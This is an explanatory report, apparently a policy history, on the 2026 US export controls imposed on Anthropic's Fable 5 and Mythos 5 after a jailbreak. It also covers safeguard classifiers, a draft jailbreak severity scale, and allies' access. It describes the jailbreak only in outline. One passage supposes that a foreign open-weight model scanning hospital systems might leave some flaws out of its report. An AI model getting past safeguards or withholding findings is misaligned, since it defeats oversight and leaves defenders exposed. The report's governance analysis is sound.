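On 15 June the Washington Post reported another cause, citing unnamed White House officials. Several other outlets, including Korean ones, repeated the Post's story without independently confirming it.

According to the Post, as summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One of those 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. The Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) understood the complaint to be that Anthropic had gone beyond what the government had approved. The two groups total about 161 organisations, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's 2 June announcement of about 150 new ones.

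Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*. SK Telecom disputes the allegation. Anthropic ended the company's access immediately when the White House asked it to, according to the Wired extract in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

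There are reasons for caution about this story. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, as the newspaper disclosed, and the story made Amazon's warning look less decisive by presenting Anthropic's partner list as the real problem. His ownership doesn't make the story false, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Wired also found no mention of the telecom company in the formal demand.

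But the dispute over the list could explain why the directive covered Mythos 5. That version already lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards and went only to selected partners, so a way to bypass those safeguards is a poor reason to restrict it. Concern about who those partners were is a better reason, and would also fit the terms of 26 June, when Commerce restored Mythos 5 only to organisations it had approved.

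The dispute over the list is unlikely to have caused the directive on its own. SK Telecom had lost its access days before the directive, and the controls ended after Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards and made promises about future models. Most probably, the jailbreak prompted the directive, and the dispute had made officials less willing to believe Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was harmless.

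### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic's supporters suspected that the export control was revenge for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The two sides were still in court in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export control and wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

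Sacks denied that the directive was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and said the administration valued the company's technical abilities. The government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar cyber capabilities, which made Anthropic look singled out. However, on 26 June it also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to the request, whereas Sacks says Anthropic turned one down.

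Hegseth's pleasure at the outcome is weak evidence that he caused it. The earlier quarrel may well have affected how each side interpreted the other's behaviour, but the evidence that it led to the directive is circumstantial.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government to block the technique Amazon had found. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

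This remedy is odd if Anthropic is right that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. When a request triggers the new classifier, Opus 4.8 takes over and may give the user much the same help. The classifier makes more sense as protection against variants of the technique that might give access to abilities only Fable 5 has, or simply as a concession to get the model back on sale.

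Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Fable 5 already had a wide "safety margin" of blocked requests that were probably harmless. This margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches mostly harmless material. Anthropic thinks all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind.

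Because attackers are rare, classifiers with a wide margin interrupt many harmless sessions for each malicious one they catch. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers trigger in 5% of all sessions. Even if they catch every malicious session, 499 of every 500 sessions they interrupt are harmless. Making the classifiers stricter would then interrupt more harmless sessions without catching any more attackers.

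### A scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had disagreed about whether a jailbreak was serious, but they had no shared way to measure severity. Anthropic began drafting a scale with four criteria, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The company that raised the alarm is therefore helping to write the scale.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
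| Capability gain | Other available tools or weaker models can do the same | Significantly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | Works on only one vulnerability | Works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

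The scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the result, but they can raise it if the scores seem to understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

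Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that produces the same behaviour today scores zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The scale would rate Amazon's report CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of the weaker models were right. The rule may have been chosen with that case in mind. It is still sensible, for the same reason that the Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. It would also have narrowed the argument in June to whether other models could do the same thing, which a laboratory can test.

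The draft does not assign scoring to an independent body, though, and a developer and a government are likely to disagree about capability gain in particular. Officials might also have classified reasons to consider a finding worse than it looks. The scale lets assessors raise a score for such reasons but does not specify whose judgement counts.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are already using to do devastating damage to banks or power grids, Anthropic says it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and has opened a programme through which researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

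### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government on 30 June:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards for testing, and hand over its threat reports before publishing them.
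- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Some of these commitments extended what Anthropic was already doing, as it had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but the legal position was new.

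So the promises were formally voluntary, but Anthropic risked another shutdown if it broke them. They also cover future models, which a directive about two models could hardly have done by itself. The government gained a continuing role in Anthropic's releases without a new law or published rule. Anthropic could offer its product again, and it said the same rules should apply to its competitors, preferably through legislation.

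The company had other reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, and that investors would worry if the government could switch off the company's models at will.

### Was access to the models an export?

The directive had two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

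A risk from those countries does not seem to justify a licence requirement for Canadians. Officials could argue that spies would easily evade a ban on listed countries by hiding their location, but a spy who can pose as a Canadian can probably pose as an American too. "Is informed" letters usually name particular customers who may be involved in weapons work. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

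Commerce also had to show that the models are "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not name any such item. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights would have affected only foreign employees who work with them, perhaps including people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

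The government would have had the most difficulty showing that using a hosted model amounts to exporting it. Commerce's 2009 opinion on remote computing was still on its website, as were opinions from 2011 and 2014 that companies read the same way. In 2016 Commerce had added that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed another bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which again suggests that Commerce lacked that power.

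Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce's best reply would be that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation. The essay objects that the deemed-export rule does not cover a program's object code, even though an engineer can, with effort, work backwards from it to the source code. The directive treated all foreign users alike, but that comparison seems right for a lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a few hundred questions and less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of queries to copy the model.

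Rozenshtein also considers the theory that a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology. Working attack code may be information necessary to use hacking tools that the regulations already cover, and the user certainly receives that code. This theory could justify controlling some answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was in dispute. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, named the two models but did not specify any class of answers.

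Free speech law gave opponents another argument. The president's emergency sanctions powers do not extend to "informational materials", an exception that arguably covers Fable 5 and its answers, according to the Harvard essay. But Commerce was relying on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exception. Opponents could still invoke the constitution directly. A customer's claim about the model's answers might be stronger than a developer's claim about its weights, because an answer in plain English looks much more like speech than a file of weights does.

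### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that uses Anthropic's models to build drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported the next day. Some of the company's developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the judge to strike down the directive and planned to ask for an order blocking its enforcement in the meantime.

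Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and also raised the exception for informational materials. It called the harm to its business existential, because a company that falls behind its competitors in such a fast-moving field may never catch up.

Anthropic did not join the case, although it had the most at stake and knew the facts best. When The Next Web asked for comment, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was negotiating with the same officials and already fighting the Pentagon in court, so another lawsuit might have delayed the return of its models.

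Legion dropped its suit after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never decided that question, or whether using a hosted model is an export. Commerce can therefore send a similar letter to Anthropic or another developer. A new plaintiff would have to start from the beginning, and the government could again lift the control before a judge ruled.

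## Allied governments without access, June to August 2026

The directive of 12 June made no exception for allies, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a hospital in Toronto, as it would have for an intelligence agency in Beijing.

Many allied organisations had only just gained access. On 2 June Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to more than fifteen countries. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, citing the Financial Times, lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among them. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier in June.

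The practical loss in the first days was smaller than the outcry suggested. Mythos 5 was three days old, some Glasswing participants still had Mythos Preview, and foreigners could still buy Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's models. Allied governments had more reason to worry about how they had lost access, because an American official had ended it in one evening without notice.

### Britain and the "zero chance"

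Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, reportedly tried to get his country exempted from the ban. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a weekend of lobbying by his government, which ended when a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reposted on the blog Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026).

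Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), a Russian news item. Both accounts could be true, since diplomats can press for access for days without formally requesting it. The denial was also convenient for Starmer because Washington had just turned him down.

Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that American officials had indicated any rollback of the ban was more likely to apply worldwide than to allies alone. The rollback did apply worldwide for Fable 5, but American organisations got access to Mythos 5 first.

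The worry in London went beyond cyber defence. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) argued that if such blocks became frequent, British companies that build products on American models would fall behind. The government seems to have shared the concern. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British ministries, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

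### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, three days after the ban. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations raised the idea of "trusted partners" with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the directive. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, says the partners could be countries or companies.

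If Washington trusts a country, that country's government can decide which of its hospitals and banks most need the model. But if Washington trusts companies one at a time, American officials choose among French banks, for example, and the French government has no say. The arrangement Lutnick approved on 26 June went company by company, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on it was American.

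At a lunch with Trump and the heads of the main AI companies on 17 June, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe and America would both gain if Europeans could safely use the best models, because the two use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. German chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology to be available to all countries but admitted that Europe also had to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

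President Macron of France warned that the American companies leading the AI race would themselves suffer if the United States could cut off access overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said democracies needed the models to protect critical infrastructure. InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026) reports both statements, and also that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted every country present to get cyber defence tools.

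The summit produced no agreement on access. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set AI rules, and Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding followed. The White House said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies". Macron called the talks productive and expected democratic countries to set up a platform for common standards over the following months.

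Canada supported the coalition, but according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*, its leader said the ban showed the risk of relying on a small cluster of powerful American companies. These views are compatible, because a seat in a coalition is worth most to a country that cannot build the models itself.

The European Commission first responded that the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. The Commission also objected to the ban in principle, saying that security was a shared concern and that measures to protect it should not discriminate against partners.

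Less is publicly known about how the Japanese and South Korean governments reacted. Japan took part in the summit as a G7 member. It would have been awkward for South Korea to protest, because American officials suspected one of its companies, SK Telecom, of ties to China. The company disputes this.

Uljan Sharka, a European who runs the AI company Domyn, blamed Anthropic rather than Washington. He told Politico that officials "were pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic had advertised its models' hacking abilities. Sharka competes with Anthropic, but he had a point, because a company that describes its product as dangerous gives governments a reason to treat it that way.

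### ENISA's invitation

The best-documented case of an ally without access is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then invited it to arrange access to Mythos for the agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body in Project Glasswing.

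ENISA could not start using the model immediately because the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access. The technology site Techzine reported that, within days of the directive, ENISA learned that access was no longer possible.

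Accounts differ on what ENISA lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counts ENISA and NATO among the bodies that were using the model when the order cut them off. This is almost certainly wrong about ENISA, which lost an offer of access rather than access it already had. The Commission confirmed on 1 July that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

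The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reported that the agency was due to meet Anthropic on 18 June, as the two had arranged before the ban. By then Anthropic could not give the agency the model without an American licence, so the Commission also opened talks with the White House. After Commerce lifted the controls, the Commission said it would intensify its discussions with Anthropic.

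ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence.

The directive was in force for only 18 days, so it cannot explain all of the delay. Anthropic and the EU spent months negotiating the nature and scope of access, some of which they would have had to settle anyway. But Anthropic was also still working out with the American government which foreign partners could return, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the delay each set of talks caused.

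### When the models came back

| Users | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| US organisations | 1 July | From 26 June, if the government had approved them |
| ENISA | 1 July, as for any customer | About September |
| Other foreign Glasswing partners | 1 July, as for any customer | No general date announced |

American organisations therefore had Mythos 5 at least two months before ENISA did. Techzine reports that the model was still limited to approved American organisations after the controls ended on 30 June, so most foreign partners probably also lacked access through July and August.

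Mythos 5.1 again went first to vetted American organisations, and Anthropic again said it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible. If this pattern continues, allies will get each version at about the time Americans move on to the next. British testers did not get Mythos 5.1 either. In September, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the administration wanted American reviewers to see new models before British testers did.

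### What an ally's defenders miss

An ally without access to the model still benefits from the work of those who have it. When an American team fixes a flaw in Firefox or the Linux kernel, users in Germany get the fix too. Much of Glasswing's benefit in the spring reached other countries this way, and a government could share in it without having any participants in the programme.

But a national health service also runs software that nobody else uses, such as a patient record system written for one country's rules and decades of code connecting laboratories to it. American defenders have no copy of that code, no permission to test it and little reason to ask for either. Configurations also differ. Two hospitals can run the same firewall, but one may have a forgotten rule that lets anyone in, and a patch from abroad won't remove it.

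Patches developed elsewhere can even add to an ally's burden, because attackers can use a published patch to work out the flaw it fixes, so defenders have to install it quickly. A hospital with the model could use it to identify which of several hundred new patches matter on its own network, but without the model it has to do this more slowly, with whatever staff and weaker tools it has.

Suppose an American hospital network gets a model like Mythos Preview on 7 April and an allied network gets it three months later, on 7 July. Attackers get an equivalent model between 7 August and 7 November, as in the earlier estimate. Each network has a flaw in its own records system and repairs it in about four and a half months, the fast timetable from the earlier example, which includes 60 days to install the patch at every site.

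| | American network | Allied network |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the model | 7 April | 7 July |
| Head start if attackers catch up on 7 August | 122 days | 31 days |
| Head start if attackers catch up on 7 November | 214 days | 123 days |
| Finishes installing the patch | 20 August | 20 November |
| Compared with 7 November | 79 days early | 13 days late |

The allied network loses 91 days, about 43% of the longer head start and 75% of the shorter one, so a delay of fixed length does more harm the faster attackers catch up. In this example, if attackers need the full seven months, the American patients' records are safe in time, but the delay leaves the allied patients' records exposed.

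An ally can recover some of this time by working faster. If the allied network installed its patch in two weeks instead of 60 days, it would finish on 5 October, a month ahead of the later date. The ally could also start in April with a model that anyone can buy. If that model found six of every ten flaws in the records system, the delay would affect only the other four, though those might well be the ones that nobody finds until attackers have the better model.

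ENISA waited roughly three months for access. It runs no hospitals itself and mostly helps other organisations protect themselves, so a delay in its access holds back advice to many organisations at once but doesn't stop them from searching their own code with other tools.

### Should allies have been exempt?

At least one good argument supports the official who called an exception illogical. The stated problem was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which would have worked as well in London as anywhere else. Anybody could sign up for Fable 5, so a foreign agent could have used it through a British company.

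Even if British lobbying had won a legal exemption for British citizens, Fable 5 would probably have stayed unavailable in Britain, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Waiting for the model's worldwide return was arguably the quickest way for everyone to regain access.

The argument against exceptions is different for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew which organisations were using it. The concern is leakage, since every added partner is another place where a thief can steal an account or an insider can misuse one. A bank in Frankfurt employs people from dozens of countries, and American officials can check the owners and staff of an American company much more easily than those of a German one. They would have to take some of the German government's vetting on trust.

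These drawbacks are real, but there is little evidence that they were large. SK Telecom is the only foreign partner that officials are publicly known to have objected to, and nobody has published evidence that it misused the model. A badly chosen partner can do damage, but Anthropic hosts Mythos 5 and can end a partner's access the same day. Distillation remains possible, which is a reason to monitor heavy users wherever they are.

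Commerce's conduct weakened the argument about foreign staff. On 26 June it let approved organisations give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees. A French engineer could then use the model at an American bank but not at a French one. Officials had evidently decided that a trusted employer was enough protection, and it is hard to see why only American employers could provide it. Mayer Brown describes the permission as a release to specific partners, and Commerce could have released the model to a foreign hospital in the same way. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had already exempted companies in eighteen partner countries, subject to security conditions.

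Chatham House objects more broadly to the American position, arguing that tight restrictions do not fully stop a valuable technology from spreading and that shutting out allies does nothing to prepare the United States for a shared emergency such as an AI-enabled financial crash. More than 120 specialists wrote to the Commerce Department to contest the directive, according to Clubic.

The case for giving allies access starts from the networks they share with the United States. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software, now known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian tax accounting program. It spread through company networks to the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and did billions of dollars of damage. Hardly any American defender would have thought to examine the Ukrainian program, and a flaw that only an ally is placed to find can still cost Americans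 a great deal.

The argument about intelligence ties is harder to test. Allied agencies warn each other about attacks, and an ally that can search its own systems has more to report. Chatham House thinks excluding foreign defenders and safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a crisis. That seems likely over time, but there is no public sign that allies shared less with Washington during these months.

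Loss of trust is easier to see, though it was limited. Britain reviewed its exposure, French politicians called for faster support for the AI company Mistral, and the Commission had to bargain with the White House over a private company's product. But the EU's push for independence began before the ban, and the same governments kept asking for American models all summer. They were more interested in protecting themselves against another cut-off than in giving up those models.

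On balance, refusing exceptions was defensible for Fable 5, since the ban was short and an exemption might not have worked. The case for refusing them was much weaker for Mythos 5 after 26 June, because officials were by then approving organisations one by one. They could have given a few dozen foreign hospitals, power companies and banks the kind of defence-only access that ENISA eventually received.

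### Building models at home

The most ambitious response was for allies to build their own models. The European Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act earlier in June, before the ban. According to Solicitors Journal, the act would support AI research, particularly in cybersecurity, expand data centres in the EU and push public buyers towards European cloud providers. Existing EU programmes, member states and private investors would fund it.

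The Act would not have helped a hospital in 2026, because the European Parliament and the member states still had to agree on the text and data centres take years to build. Solicitors Journal doubts that the EU can create a thriving AI industry through laws and subsidies so late. Preferring European providers may also leave public bodies with worse tools now, if the best ones run elsewhere.

Britain had recently launched a fund to invest in British AI start-ups. France has Mistral, Europe's leading developer, which was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion. Semafor put Anthropic's estimated valuation at roughly 40 times that, which would be over $900 billion. Valuation is a crude measure of ability, but it indicates how much a company can raise to buy chips and hire researchers. On that measure, a few billion euros of public money would not close the gap.

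Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said at Evian that countries needed an AI supply chain they could control. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, called the ban "a massive wake-up call" and said that dependence on a few American companies harmed allies' resilience and sovereignty. Both men's companies sell the alternative they recommend, but neither company had a model publicly known to match Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Cohere also has backing from Nvidia, the American chip designer. A letter to Anthropic would not cut off access to a national model, but some American export rules could still affect one trained on American chips.

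Building places to test and use other people's models is a smaller and more realistic project for allies. The Commission and ENISA were working on a secure testing platform, which they expected to finish by the end of 2026. It would remove one cause of ENISA's delay because the safeguards would already be in place when the next offer came.

### Buying from more than one company

OpenAI had offered Europeans GPT-5.5-Cyber a month before the ban. George Osborne made the offer in a letter to the Commission that set out an "OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026). The June directive did not cover that model, so a European security team that lost Mythos 5 could still apply to OpenAI for it or buy the ordinary GPT-5.5.

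TechRepublic concluded from UK AISI's tests that European institutions could now protect themselves as well with OpenAI's model as with Mythos. That conclusion was fair for the first version of Mythos Preview, but a later version did better in the institute's tests, and Mythos 5 was newer still. OpenAI's offer replaced a good part of what Europeans had lost, but probably not the hardest searches.

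A second American supplier protects an ally if one company refuses access or is ordered to withhold it. It gives less protection if the US government seeks to limit access to both. After the administration's request over GPT-5.6, Europeans could not get either supplier's newest models for a while.

Contracts can reduce the harm to customers when a government order interrupts an AI service. Solicitors Journal explains that most AI vendors' standard terms leave the customer with the whole risk of such an order. The provider may suspend the service, and the customer often has to keep paying. A large customer can negotiate for proper notice, a lower fee if the provider substitutes a weaker model, the right to leave without penalty, and a duty on the provider to identify and obtain the export permits it needs.

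These terms are worth having, but they mostly settle who bears the financial loss. No contract can oblige Anthropic to break American law, and a refund will not help a hospital find the flaw in its records system. A small clinic is also unlikely to get such terms. The journal's better advice is to avoid building any critical process around a single model, though staff then have to test the fallback and keep it working during the months when nobody needs it.

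### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is the only one of these alternatives that no foreign government can switch off once an ally has a copy. The ally can run it on its own machines and use it on confidential code without sending anything abroad. In the summer of 2026 the strongest candidates were the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and, from July, Kimi K3. They are fairly cheap to run for an organisation that has the hardware, though the largest need a data centre.

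A government would have to weigh the risks before letting a Chinese company's model look for security weaknesses in its hospitals' computer systems. Running the model on isolated machines prevents it from sending its findings elsewhere, but it might still leave some of them out of its report, so the hospital would want to compare its results with those of another tool. Future models might also be unavailable, because the developer could decide not to release them or Beijing could forbid their release.

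These models were also weaker than the best American ones, though on many neglected systems they would still find plenty to repair.

Allies that depend on open-weight models can keep their access permanently, but their defenders get no head start on attackers. A developer publishes the weights to everyone at once, so defenders and the criminals attacking them can download the model on the same day. A much better open-weight model would not change this, and neither would more money or computing power.

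## Washington takes part in release decisions, June to October 2026

Ten days before the June export ban, President Trump signed an order that left developers and officials to settle such questions by agreement. Officials had 60 days to work out the details. OpenAI had a new model ready before they finished, so there were no written rules when the government first took part in a release.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

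The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the government gets access for up to 30 days, followed by "trusted partners", who are meant to use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A developer that declines faces no penalty.

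The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. News reports often didn't make this distinction. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for instance, describes access for up to 30 days "before release". The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partner stage may last. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* concludes that the government and a developer could keep a model among a few partners indefinitely.

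A draft from May would have given the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

The NSA director must consult other officials before deciding which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The classified benchmark used for this decision measures only cyber skills, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons would presumably not be covered.

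The order also required the Treasury to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline for setting it up as 2 July. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop several teams from scanning the same software, check the flaws they find, decide which repairs come first and help distribute the patches. This was a sensible response to a problem from the spring, when Anthropic found flaws faster than maintainers could patch them.

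Another provision directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help defenders get suitable tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are among the organisations a developer is least likely to choose on its own.

Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. White House officials have cited the clause as a bar on mandatory licensing, but its wording is narrower than that. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so Commerce could use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue under the licensing clause.

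Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme this way, because he would have needed a statute and the order cites none.

### The first test: GPT-5.6

On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked for it to. In a memo the next day he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

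The White House made the request through the national cyber director's office and the office that advises the president on science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

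OpenAI's own results were broadly consistent with that comparison. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" threshold of its safety framework. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

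The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's public post was more careful, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not necessarily mean the government approved them. Altman's memo is probably more reliable, since he wrote it for employees who had to carry out the launch, whereas in the public post OpenAI also had to avoid embarrassing the officials whose goodwill it needed.

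OpenAI criticized the arrangement, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The limit of 20 companies was much narrower than the cyber access OpenAI had promised to thousands of vetted individuals in April. It accepted the limit as the fastest way to a broad release.

A source told Axios that CAISI did further tests during the preview and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

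Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" to end the preview. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". Reuters could not immediately verify the approval (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). The official's denial was correct as a statement of law, but it is harder to accept as a description of what happened, because Fortune later reported that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders.

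Nobody has published what CAISI found, or which changes OpenAI made because of the talks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the preview caught a serious problem or only reassured officials, or whether it was worth the 13 days.

### Gold Eagle

CNBC reported in mid-July that officials were choosing the first users of new models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, took the report to mean that Anthropic's Glasswing list and OpenAI's Daybreak list now needed government approval. The White House denied giving approvals.

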